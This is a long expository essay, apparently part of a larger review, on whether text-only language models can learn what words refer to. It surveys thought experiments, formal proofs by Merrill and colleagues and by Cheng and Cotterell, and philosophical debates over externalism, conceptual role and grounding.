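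Søgaard illustrates this with a radio that picks up only talk shows and learns the colour words from them. "Violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones. From such differences, after years of listening, the radio has arranged the colour words much as people perceive the colours. The radio also has a camera with a single pixel. If the camera's colours have the same arrangement, the radio can match each word to its colour, unless the arrangement is perfectly symmetrical.

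Søgaard also ran an experiment with a language model, BERT, and a separate image model. A program learned from a small number of matched images and words to convert one model's embeddings into the other's. For 68% of the new images, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 words. Larger language models did better. Because the program started with some matched pairs, the experiment supports the claim that the two arrangements are similar, but not the stronger claim that a learner could match them without help.

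Ramidi and Scharp (2026) defend a wider version of the idea in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that embeddings learned separately from text, images, sound and brain activity share an underlying structure. They present this as a rival to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which inspired the work on passages and pictures. Huh and colleagues think models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp take this to mean reality at its most fundamental, and reject that claim.

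Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure comes from people, who experience the world in certain patterns and leave those patterns in whatever they write, photograph or record. One of their reasons is that words for things that don't exist also match across languages. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, as *dragão* is to *serpente* and *monstro* in Portuguese, and this match doesn't depend on real dragons. They also cite an experiment from John Locke, in which someone warms one hand, cools the other and puts both into the same bowl of water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so "hot" and "cold" partly describe the person.

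They acknowledge that the shared structure may be partly artificial. Many embedding methods have similar training goals, which can give different data similar structures. Some common measures of agreement can also overstate it. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, usually from about the height of a human head, and microphones are designed for the sounds people hear. Text and images could therefore match because people made both. This would matter little to an octopus trying to understand people, but it would matter to one trying to match human words with its own view of the sea.

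Ramidi and Scharp give their octopus a camera. The octopus turns its pictures into embeddings and tries many ways of aligning them with the embeddings of the islanders' words until one fits. Once it has identified some of the words, it can also turn words into pictures, and can produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one.

### A text-only model has no camera

The argument's main weakness is that it requires something to match the text with. Ramidi and Scharp say that the octopus can learn what words refer to "if it knows what the embedding vectors for one language or modality refer to". Søgaard's radio also has a camera, and Schnaus's program has photographs, but Bender and Koller's octopus receives only messages. Guerzhoy's suggestion about the tides would use the octopus's experience of the sea, but a text-only model has no such experience.

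More languages would not help such a model. It could match English with Thai and Thai with Cherokee, and learn that ᏒᎦᏔ goes with "apple". But if it doesn't know what "apple" refers to, it now has two words for something unknown. It is still on Harnad's merry-go-round, where symbols lead only to other symbols. Biewald already knows what apples are, so matching ᏒᎦᏔ with "apple" tells him what the Cherokee word means. The successes of word matching are therefore good evidence about what a person could learn from Cherokee text, but poor evidence about a model that doesn't start with any knowledge of what words refer to.

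A few known matches might make it much easier to find others. Ramidi and Scharp describe Kaarina Aho and colleagues' simulation of how children learn words. A program given the matching images for 21 words paired two new words with two new images correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 83 known words, it was right about 90% of the time. A learner with a few dozen grounded words might then add others by comparing patterns, as well as through definitions. The program still needed an initial set of matched words and images.

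A defender of Søgaard could reply that the model need not do the matching itself, because a researcher with both the model and a collection of photographs can do it. The match succeeds only because the model has already arranged its words in the right way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks, as William Benzon does, that word forms have no connection to the world. If text had no such connection, a program could not use it to tell pictures of cats from pictures of aeroplanes.

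But the model can't necessarily do what the researcher can. Suppose someone finds a street plan with no names on it. Anyone with aerial photographs of enough towns could work out which town it shows, so the plan contains the information. Someone with only the plan can't identify the town, however long they study it. They can still work out which streets meet and how to get from one corner to another, much as a text-only model can answer questions about apples.

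Ramidi and Scharp have another reply, which doesn't need a camera or a researcher. They argue that a model's words have meaning if they occur in the right patterns and those patterns came about in the right way, through people's experience of the world. The street plan is a plan of a particular town because a surveyor measured that town, whether or not the plan's owner knows which town it is. Similarly, "apple" could refer to apples in a text-only model's output because the model learned the word from people who had eaten them. Ramidi and Scharp only sketch this theory. If it is right, the model's words can refer to things without any matching, so the success of the matching experiments is not what makes them refer. It would also mean that someone who copied out a page of Cherokee without understanding it was writing words that refer to things.

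Models that accept images can match words with pictures, and they usually don't have to work out the matches unaided, because their training pictures come with captions. Bender and Koller's pile of unconnected photographs is no longer a realistic description of what these models learn from. The objection about the missing camera still applies to models trained only on text.

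## What can be proved about recovering meaning from text

Matching words by their patterns fails if two words have exactly the same pattern, however much text there is. Several researchers have turned observations like this into proofs. Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every possible learner, including one with unlimited text and time. But it holds only under its assumptions, and some of these differ a good deal from how people write.

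### Three villages on a road

Three villages, Ashby, Barton and Corby, lie in that order along a road. A visitor has a map of them and a text that uses other names: "Pell is next to Quor. Quor is next to Rint." Only Barton has a neighbour on each side, so Quor must be Barton. That rules out four of the six ways to pair the names with the villages. Pell could still be Ashby and Rint Corby, or the other way round, and both sentences would be true. More sentences about which villages are neighbours would not help, because they would fit both pairings too.

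Now suppose that a river runs beside the road from Ashby to Corby, and the text adds that Pell is upstream of Quor. Ashby is upstream of Barton and Corby isn't, so Pell is Ashby. One sentence is enough because "upstream", unlike "next to", has a direction.

This works only if the visitor knows the word "upstream". If it might equally well mean "downstream", Pell could be Corby again. Another sentence, such as "The river is narrower upstream", would settle this, but only for someone who knew "narrower". gjm's decoders might have the same trouble with left and right, and a text-only model has less to work with because it has no map.

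### Putnam's cats and cherries

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a swap is always available if every word may change its meaning at once. The recipe starts with any shuffle of the things in the world, called π, which puts the thing π(x) in the place of each thing x. It then reinterprets all the words together:

- A name that referred to x now refers to π(x).
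- A word that applied to x now applies to π(x), and a word that did not apply to x does not apply to π(x).

Suppose the shuffle puts the Moon in Ashby's place. "Pell" now refers to the Moon instead of Ashby, and "village" now applies to the Moon instead of Ashby, so "Pell is a village" is still true and "Pell is a river" is still false. Every other sentence also stays true or false as before, including sentences with relations such as "upstream of" and longer ones with "not", "and" or "every".

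Putnam's example was "A cat is on a mat". He reinterpreted it so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world.

If what a learner's words refer to depended only on which sentences are true, no amount of text could fix it. That is good support for Bender's conclusion, but the argument also applies to everything an English speaker believes, and English speakers do refer to cats. Something besides true sentences must therefore fix reference for them, and contact with cats is an obvious candidate. Putnam answered that a theory about such contact is only more sentences, which a shuffle can also reinterpret. Critics replied that the contact itself fixes reference, whatever anyone says about it. If they are right, Biewald has something that a text-only model lacks, unless the model can inherit it from the people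 who wrote its training text, as Ramidi and Scharp suggest.

Another philosopher, David Lewis, thought that some interpretations are better than others because they assign words to natural groups of things. Cats are such a group, but a random shuffle would usually make "cat" refer to a mix of unrelated things. This reply resembles Guerzhoy's appeal to simplicity, and it would help a model as much as a person.

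Text also records how often people write each sentence, which rules out many partial swaps. If a language exchanged its words for left and right and changed nothing else, its books would describe most people as left-handed. Putnam's shuffle changes what all the words refer to at once but leaves every string in place, so frequencies cannot be used to detect it. But the shuffle also preserves many relations between expressions, such as whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Text might therefore reveal those relations even if it cannot reveal what the phrases refer to.

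### Learning from equations

Programmers often write such relations down. Bender and Koller imagined a learner that reads all the Java code on the website GitHub but never sees a program run, and they doubted that it could learn what the code does. They conceded that tests within the code might help. A Python programmer may write `assert x == 3`, which stops the program unless x equals 3. Since programmers want their tests to pass, most such lines are true in working code. English has rough equivalents, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

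Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much meaning a learner could recover from assertions. Their learner can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get the right answer. Real text gives less help than this, so if this learner fails, one that has only the assertions people happen to write will fail too.

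The result depends on whether the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent because 2+6 equals 8 wherever it appears, but a language with variables is not, because x+6 equals 8 after x is set to 2 and 9 after x is set to 3.

In a strongly transparent language, a simple method always works. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To label 2+6, it asks whether 2+6 equals the first string on the list, then the second, and so on until the answer is yes. This happens at 8, so the label is 8's position on the list. 5+3 gets the same label, because that search also stops at 8. The search always ends, since the list includes the original expression. Two expressions get the same label exactly when they have the same value.

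The label is a position in a list of strings, so the learner cannot tell from it what eight is. If someone shuffled all the values in Putnam's way, every answer and every label would stay the same. The learner has something like Harnad's Chinese dictionary with perfect cross-references. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system with only text cannot understand meaning if meaning is a link to objects in the real world. They ask only whether it can imitate understanding by getting relations such as sameness right.

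Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary training achieves what the proof allows. Their language has the symbols T and F for true and false, and signs for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). They trained a model built like a small GPT-2 on true equations such as

(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)

They then trained a simple classifier to judge, from the model's internal representations, whether two expressions it had never seen had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% when it used an untrained model's representations. For a model that learned by filling in missing symbols, the same kind of classifier stayed at chance, and a more flexible one reached only 63.8%. The GPT-2-style model also fell to chance when the researchers left equations of an expression with itself out of the training text.

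This language is symmetric. Someone could read T as false, F as true, ∧ as "or" and ∨ as "and". The equation above would then mean that "false or true" has the same value as "true and true", which is correct. Every other true equation also stays true under this swap. So nothing in the training text determines that T stands for truth, yet the model learned almost perfectly which expressions have the same value.

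### A secret number

The task can become impossible when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of tiny programming languages, each with its own secret number, which may be any whole number or infinity. One kind of program prints whether some number n is less than the secret number, and another just prints "True". The learner has to work out for which values of n the two programs print the same thing.

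Suppose the learner asks about many values of n, the largest being 1,000, and is always told that the programs agree. The secret number could be infinity, in which case the programs always agree, or 1,001, in which case they agree only up to 1,000. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it must treat the two languages alike, and it will be wrong about one of them. The same problem arises however large the values it asks about.

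The secret number works like the key to a code, since anyone who knows it can predict what every program will print. If the learner knew that n would never exceed a million, it could also find all it needed with about twenty questions, by repeated halving.

Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version that begins "There is a number" and then says that some particular number is less than it. English has many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "it", "here" and "tomorrow", but the proof doesn't show that a learner must fail on every language with such expressions, and they say that they prove nothing about natural languages. The proof also requires the learner to give perfect answers in infinitely many contexts. A person who could see and hear would also fail if they asked the same finite list of questions, unless somebody told them the secret number. The theorem is therefore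 poor evidence that text-only learners lack something that people have.

Learning became harder, but not impossible, when Wu and colleagues changed their logical language so that an expression's value could depend on what surrounded it. The classifier's accuracy on the GPT-2-style model fell from 98.8% to 79.9%.

Disagreement between writers may be a more serious problem for real text. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues consider a collection of text by many writers with different beliefs, in which two expressions count as equal if any writer thinks they are. Even infinitely many such assertions can then fail to determine which expressions really have the same meaning.

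### What follows from what

Sentences can also be related without meaning the same thing. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the reverse. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions about speakers, anyone who knew the exact probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which.

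Their simplest speaker picks at random among the things that are true. Imagine that people with no cats, one cat and two cats are equally common. At each step, someone with no cats either writes "I have no cat" or stops. Someone with one cat writes "I have a cat" or stops. Someone with two writes "I have a cat" or "I have two cats", or stops. All the options open to a person are equally likely. A text then begins with these pairs of sentences with the following probabilities:

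| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 4/108 |
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 4/108 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 13/108 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 4/108 |

After saying "I have two cats", the speaker is as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the sentence. After saying "I have a cat", the speaker is more than three times as likely to repeat it as to add "I have two cats", because some people who have a cat have only one. The rule is that x entails y exactly when *p*(xy) = *p*(xx), where *p*(xy) is the probability of x followed by y. Someone who could not read English could apply this rule to the probabilities and correctly conclude that the first sentence entails the second but the second does not entail the first.

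Real people do not choose true sentences at random, so the proof also covers a more realistic speaker, based on the ideas of the philosopher Paul Grice. This speaker prefers sentences that tell the listener something new and avoids long or complicated ones. The rule becomes

*p*(xy) / *p*(x$) = *p*(yy) / *p*(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself, where saying y again would tell the listener nothing. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after y, so x must already have conveyed it.

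*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a correction to the earlier proof, because a sentence that nearly contradicts x can also pass the test.

The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. Merrill and colleagues estimate that someone who counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them, roughly the training data of GPT-3, to apply the rule to four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. But the rule also needs the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row, which people rarely do, so a model may estimate this probability poorly.

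When Merrill and colleagues tried the rule on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, the scores distinguished entailment from its absence better than chance. On the general collections of examples, however, they did so in the opposite direction, because sentences that followed from what came before were more likely than the theory predicts. This pattern was stronger in better models. For sentences that tested "and" and "or", the direction the theory predicts worked better.

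A likely reason is that people repeat themselves and sum up. One restaurant reviewer complained at length about watery oysters and then concluded, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were implied by the five sentences before them. A writer who always avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000.

Examples labelled by people showed the researchers that the rule was backwards. Someone with only the probabilities and the wrong idea of how people talk would have concluded that unrelated sentences follow from each other. So the proof shows that text contains information about entailment for a reader who knows enough about speakers. A text-only learner would have to learn about speakers from the text too.

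Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general result that assumes much less. A relation between the meanings of sentences can be worked out from the probabilities of texts if, and only if, any two ways of assigning meanings that disagree about the relation also give some text different probabilities. When this condition holds, the proof shows that a rule for working out the relation exists, but it doesn't supply the rule, and a computer may not be able to carry the rule out. Merrill and colleagues think it uncontroversial that meaning influences what people say, and conclude that a perfect language model would encode every relation of this kind.

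Unlike entailment, reference cannot be recovered from the probabilities of texts produced by speakers like these. Putnam's shuffle changes what words refer to but keeps each sentence true in the same situations, so it changes neither the entailments nor the probability of any text. Someone could therefore learn from an ideal language model that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not whether either sentence is about cats or cherries.

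### Words without their situation

Cheng and Cotterell approach the problem from the other end, by asking how well any listener can recover what a speaker means from the words alone. Their model of communication has three parts:

- M, the meaning that the speaker intends
- C, the context, which is everything except the current utterance, including who is speaking, what they can see and what they said before
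- U, the utterance

They measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the words. H(M|U,C) is what remains for someone who also knows the context. The difference between them is I(M;C|U), the information that the context adds to the words:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

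Suppose a language has only two pronouns. One means either "I" or "you", and the other means either "he" or "she". Speakers refer to each of the four people equally often and always point at the person they mean. A listener who hears a pronoun but can't see the speaker has two equally likely possibilities left, so H(M|U) is one bit. Seeing the speaker point removes that uncertainty, so H(M|U,C) is zero. The pointing therefore supplies the whole bit, and the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1.

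From this uncertainty Cheng and Cotterell derive a ceiling on how often any system can guess the meaning from the words. If *p* is the proportion of correct guesses and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then

*p* ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(*p*)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is correct. Since *p* appears on both sides, a computer has to find the largest value that fits. With four meanings and one bit of uncertainty, that value is about 81%. The listener who can't see the pointing will be right only 50% of the time, because each pronoun leaves an even choice. Nobody can exceed the ceiling, but it may be well above what anyone can reach. More training cannot raise it, because it depends on the language and not on the listener.

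Cheng and Cotterell also adapt the proof to meanings that vary continuously, such as colours, where a guess counts as correct if it is close enough.

### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

They tested the ceiling on Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener will know who is meant. After dinner with a friend, someone can ask, in effect, "Have chewing gum?" and mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The researchers used 904,996 short subtitles from Chinese television, each with one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant.

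The researchers ran the subtitles through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also been trained on images. For each model, they trained a small decoder network to use the model's internal representation of the subtitle to choose the pronoun. Their baseline was a program that gives the pronoun if it appears in the subtitle and otherwise guesses "I". The baseline got 85% right, and none of the models did considerably better. The researchers give the ceiling as 0.93 in a figure and 0.94 in the text.

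These percentages look high because about four-fifths of the subtitles included the pronoun. For the dropped pronouns alone, the baseline's score implies that guessing "I" was right about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling corresponds to being right roughly two-thirds of the time.

This ceiling may be too low, because the researchers seem to have ignored the rest of the sentence when they calculated it. They count only 13 possible utterances, the 12 pronouns and no pronoun. But the other words give clues about the pronoun. A question about chewing gum, for example, is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". A system that used such clues well could in principle go above 0.93 without violating the theorem, since the true uncertainty would be lower than the estimate.

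The colour test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which two people see the same three coloured chips. One describes a chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the other has to click on it. The researchers kept only rounds where the listener chose correctly, then asked how closely a decoder could estimate the colour from the description alone. Each of the three dimensions of colour ran from 0 to 1, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour. The ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

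People did better because they had an easier task. "Purple" covers a wide range of colours, but it is enough for a listener who can see one purple chip and two green ones. The ceiling is again only an estimate, because Cheng and Cotterell measured the remaining uncertainty by training a classifier on the models' representations. A better classifier would have left less uncertainty and given a higher ceiling.

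The two tests are more useful as rough measurements of how much information the situation adds to the words than as checks on the limit. Neither could have refuted the limit, because it is a theorem.

### A fluent reader has the same ceiling

Cheng and Cotterell present their result as a limit on what any system can learn from text, and connect it to Bender and Koller's octopus. The octopus cannot see the islands, and nobody has taught it what any of the words mean. The decoder in these experiments cannot see what the text describes either, but it was trained on examples paired with their meanings. In the Mandarin test it learned from about 40,000 subtitles, each labelled with the pronoun the speaker meant. In the colour test it learned from descriptions paired with the actual colours.

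A fluent reader of Mandarin who saw one of these subtitles on a slip of paper would face the same limit as the models. They would understand the Mandarin for "Have chewing gum?" but not know for certain who was supposed to have the gum. Training a model on images does not remove the limit, because a typed subtitle still gives it only the words. The theorem restricts what a system can get from its input when interpreting it, whatever it was trained on.

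The limit is also less severe for longer texts, because Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, and a language model can read it. From the rest of the scene, a model might learn that two friends have just finished dinner and that one of them wants something to chew. It still lacks the parts of the situation that nobody put into words.

An unread script presents a different problem, because the reader doesn't know which meaning goes with which sentence. Suppose every Cherokee sentence had exactly one meaning, whatever the situation. H(M|U) would be zero and the ceiling would be 100%, so a fluent reader could recover every meaning from the page. Biewald would still recover none of them, even if he knew exactly who wrote the page, when and why.

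## What it would be to have access to meaning

If Biewald could read Cherokee, he would know what the writer of a sentence about apples wanted to tell him and which fruit the words referred to. He would connect the word for apple with trees, peeling and pie, and the words would feel meaningful to him. He misses all of this on a page he can't read, so the example can't show whether a text-only model might have some of it without the rest.

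People also mean different things when they say that a model does or doesn't understand. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that training on text alone could give a model a nontrivial understanding of language. Those who agreed may have been thinking of how well a model relates concepts to one another, and those who disagreed may have been thinking of its lack of contact with things like apples, in which case they were not contradicting each other.

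Four senses of "access to meaning" get different answers:

| | Biewald with a page of Cherokee | A text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent: what the writer is trying to convey | knows that the writer had an intention, but not what it was | can probably infer a good deal about writers' intentions; whether it has its own is in dispute |
| Reference: which things the words pick out | can't tell, although the words on the page do refer | its words may refer because of how people have used them, even if it can't tell what they refer to |
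| Conceptual role: how a concept relates to other concepts | has the concepts but can't connect them with the Cherokee words | has much of it, but least where bodily movement is concerned |
| Felt understanding | has none, and notices that it is missing | unknown |

### Inferring intentions and having them

Communicative intent is most of what Bender and Koller mean by "meaning". Biewald assumes that somebody wrote the Cherokee page to say something. A model starts training without this assumption, but it may later learn a lot about intentions, because they affect what people write next. If one character in a story says "It's cold in here" and another closes the window, the remark was probably a request. A model that predicts this response has learned something about what such remarks are for.

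Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, find it plausible that models increasingly learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict their words. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that representing other people's intentions is different from forming one's own. For example, a novelist can work out what a murderer would say without intending to kill anyone.

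Whether a model has intentions depends partly on what counts as an intention. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, distinguish intending to express something from intending to achieve something. They argue that models have the first kind of intention because their sentences come from internal states that represent what the sentences say. They also think models probably plan ahead in a rudimentary way. Anthropic later found some evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it wrote the line that ended with it. But planning to end a line with a particular word is different from planning to tell someone something.

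### Peano and the ants

Suppose ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a student of logic, texts the same sentence to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. Luke has still said something about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen adapted this example from Putnam to ask whether a language model is more like Luke or the ants.

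Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, and the one sentence he has read about him is true only of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still be wrong when they point at an elm and call it a beech. Externalism is the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, as it does in these cases.

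Suppose a model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces the same false claim. Like Luke, the model has never met Peano and believes nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community of speakers who pass the name along. They think models look closer to Luke than to the ants, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also limit their argument to a model's words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

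If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Putnam's swap of cats for cherries isn't a problem here. The history of the word "cat" has already fixed what it refers to, so nobody has to work that out from text alone. Bender could accept this and still hold that a model can't learn what "cat" refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves point out that she and Koller were mainly asking about learning.

### The reply that people refer and words don't

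Baggio and Murphy agree that the answer matters a lot. If "Peano" in a model's biography of him referred to nobody, the biography could contain no mistakes until a reader had interpreted it. But they think the argument from history covers only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". The word "here" refers to wherever the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. The word "us" refers to the people the speaker has in mind. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that someone once named. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, defends an argument like Mandelkern and Linzen's, similarly limited to proper names and what he calls paradigm terms.

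Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people refer to things by using words, which don't refer on their own. A reader sees the same marks on Luke's phone as in the sand and supposes that Luke meant something by the ones on the phone, but a virus could have produced them. Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They take it as obvious that nothing would follow about reference, however fluent the model became.

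Mandelkern and Linzen could say the same, because accidental trails have no history of use. The example shows that the right strings are not enough, which both sides already believed, but it leaves open whether strings with the right history are enough.

As a compromise, Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's text can be *about* something even if the model can't refer to it. A summary of physics papers would then be about electrons, and a physicist could check it for errors, which for the physicist is nearly as good as reference.

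Another critic, Ostertag (2025), argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a term's history does not generally ground its reference. The argument draws on work about explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. A signpost can explain why a driver arrived in one town rather than another without explaining what moved the car. Similarly, the history of "water" might explain why the word refers to this liquid rather than some other liquid without being what makes it refer at all.

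Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that even Kripke, who made these chains famous, didn't think history was enough. He required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reads him in much the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen accept a weak version of this condition, in which a speaker needs only an implicit intention to follow the community's usage. Young children have this intention although they can't explain what reference is, and ants don't, but it remains an open question whether models do.

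### Copying a Cherokee word

By the same reasoning, someone who copies Cherokee without understanding it might write words that refer. Suppose Biewald copies the word ᏒᎦᏔ from a menu into a notebook because he likes the shapes, not intending to use it as a word. A Cherokee reader would still understand it to mean "apple", but it would be odd to say that Biewald had mentioned apples.

Suppose instead that Biewald writes the word on an order slip and hands it to the waiter. He now intends it to mean whatever the restaurant means by it, so he satisfies Mandelkern and Linzen's condition. He has referred to apples and ordered one without knowing it, and a waiter who brought him a pear would be making a mistake.

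If reference is this easy, a model's words could refer even if the model were as ignorant as Biewald in the restaurant. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but also a weaker objection to Bender, who was talking about knowing what the words mean.

A language model does more than copy, however. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, contrasts models with photocopiers. The meaning of a photocopy comes from the person who wrote the original, but a model mostly writes sentences that nobody has written or thought before. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains how a model's output could have meaning without an original author. It places ChatGPT outside the human chains that pass on names, but holds that its output can still have a derived kind of meaning. This meaning comes from "design intention", much as a clock in an empty house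 can show the wrong time because somebody made it to tell the time.

### Meaning through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning inside the model rather than in the history of its words. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a word's link to a thing in the world, to sensations and movements, to other words, to an understanding between two speakers, or to facts in a database. They argue that only a link to the world can stop Harnad's merry-go-round. A mental picture of a horse, for instance, can't stop it, because the picture is another representation, and something still has to make it a picture of horses.

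On this account, an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, even if only through a long chain of causes, and it must have survived evolution, learning or training because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. For example, edge-detecting cells in the visual system are in error when they respond to an edge that isn't there, because their function is to detect edges.

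Text passes the first test because people who live in the world produce it. For the second test, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When developers reward accurate answers, they favour internal states that track how things are. This argument doesn't apply to a text-only model, which is rewarded only for predicting text. For such models, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively from board games. A model that learned only to predict legal moves can develop states that track the position on the board, because these states improve its predictions. But board games are a favourable case, as chess was for AlphaZero, because the moves contain everything that matters about the position.

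On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives pictures could still represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training favoured states that track the things in the pictures. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the summary, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature but understands nothing. That is true, but it doesn't refute the theory, because Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with meaning without understanding language.

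An experiment in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model might link words to situations. It used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had one token number in the notes and an unrelated one in speech, so the model had to learn that "book" in a note and "book" in speech belonged together.

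After training the model, the researchers tested it on 100 nouns. A note that mentioned a book made the spoken word "book" more predictable than a note that mentioned something else, and the model made this connection mainly in its middle layers. LSTMs, an older type of model, didn't learn it. The notes stand in for the child's surroundings, but an observer had to look at the scene and write them, so the model connected words only with other words. The effect also appeared with photographs, but that model no longer learned from text alone.

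### Borrowed meaning

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) treat the observer's contribution as central. They argue that language models get round the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text that people have already made meaningful.

They compare two ways for a person to answer a question. The person can consult reliable sources and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. If *h* is the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out, the model's answer is sound when

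*P*(AI)(*h*) ⊆ *P*(human)(*h*)

The left side is the set of claims the person takes from the model's answer, and the right side is the set a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim on the left is also on the right. A claim that is only on the left is a hallucination.

Under this definition, the standard is what people could have concluded from their sources, even if that conclusion is false. A guess that happens to be true therefore counts as a hallucination, but a mistake the model repeats from a good encyclopedia does not. Floridi and colleagues accept this odd consequence.

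In their diagram, people also have an arrow straight to the world, for experiences such as seeing that snow is white. Everyone in this dispute would accept that the model has no such arrow. Mandelkern and Linzen also hold that a model's words get their meaning from people, but they count inherited reference as reference, while Floridi and colleagues call the model's competence derivative.

Much of human reference is derivative too. Biewald has presumably never met Peano either, and depends on other people's words for nearly everything in history. But he has had direct contact with apples, snow and other people, while a text-only model has no direct contact with anything that text describes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related criticism of externalism, accepting that inherited histories can explain how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but arguing that this leaves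 something about the model's reference undescribed.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which names no object, and "perpetual motion machine", which names something that can't exist. They can also think of new things, such as an accordion the size of an aphid. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp if someone paid for it to have a letter delivered. The concept's meaning depends on how it connects with paying, letters and delivery.

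Philosophers call this the concept's conceptual role. Physics has a clear example in the equation

*f* = *m* × *a*

By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can use the equation and think sensibly about pushing a car. On one view, a large part of what they understand is how the three quantities are related.

Biewald and a text-only model have nearly opposite problems. Biewald knows how apples relate to trees and pie, but he can't attach that knowledge to ᏒᎦᏔ. The model has a word that it connects with "tree" and "pie", but it has no access to the fruit. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we can't use a model's training data or training task to determine how much meaning it has. We would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The Cherokee page would then be the wrong kind of evidence,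 because it illustrates the model's input.

They argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts helped to produce it. Their analogy is AlphaFold, a program that learned to predict the shapes of single proteins. It never encountered a zinc ion in training, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. The analogy also helps their opponents, because AlphaFold leaves room for the right kind of thing in the right place, but a chemist has to identify it as zinc.

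*The Vector Grounding Problem* allows that the meaning of a word like "and", which connects statements, may consist entirely of relations among representations. For most other words, it holds that such relations never connect those representations to the world. Piantadosi and Hill lean the other way, but they still treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like.

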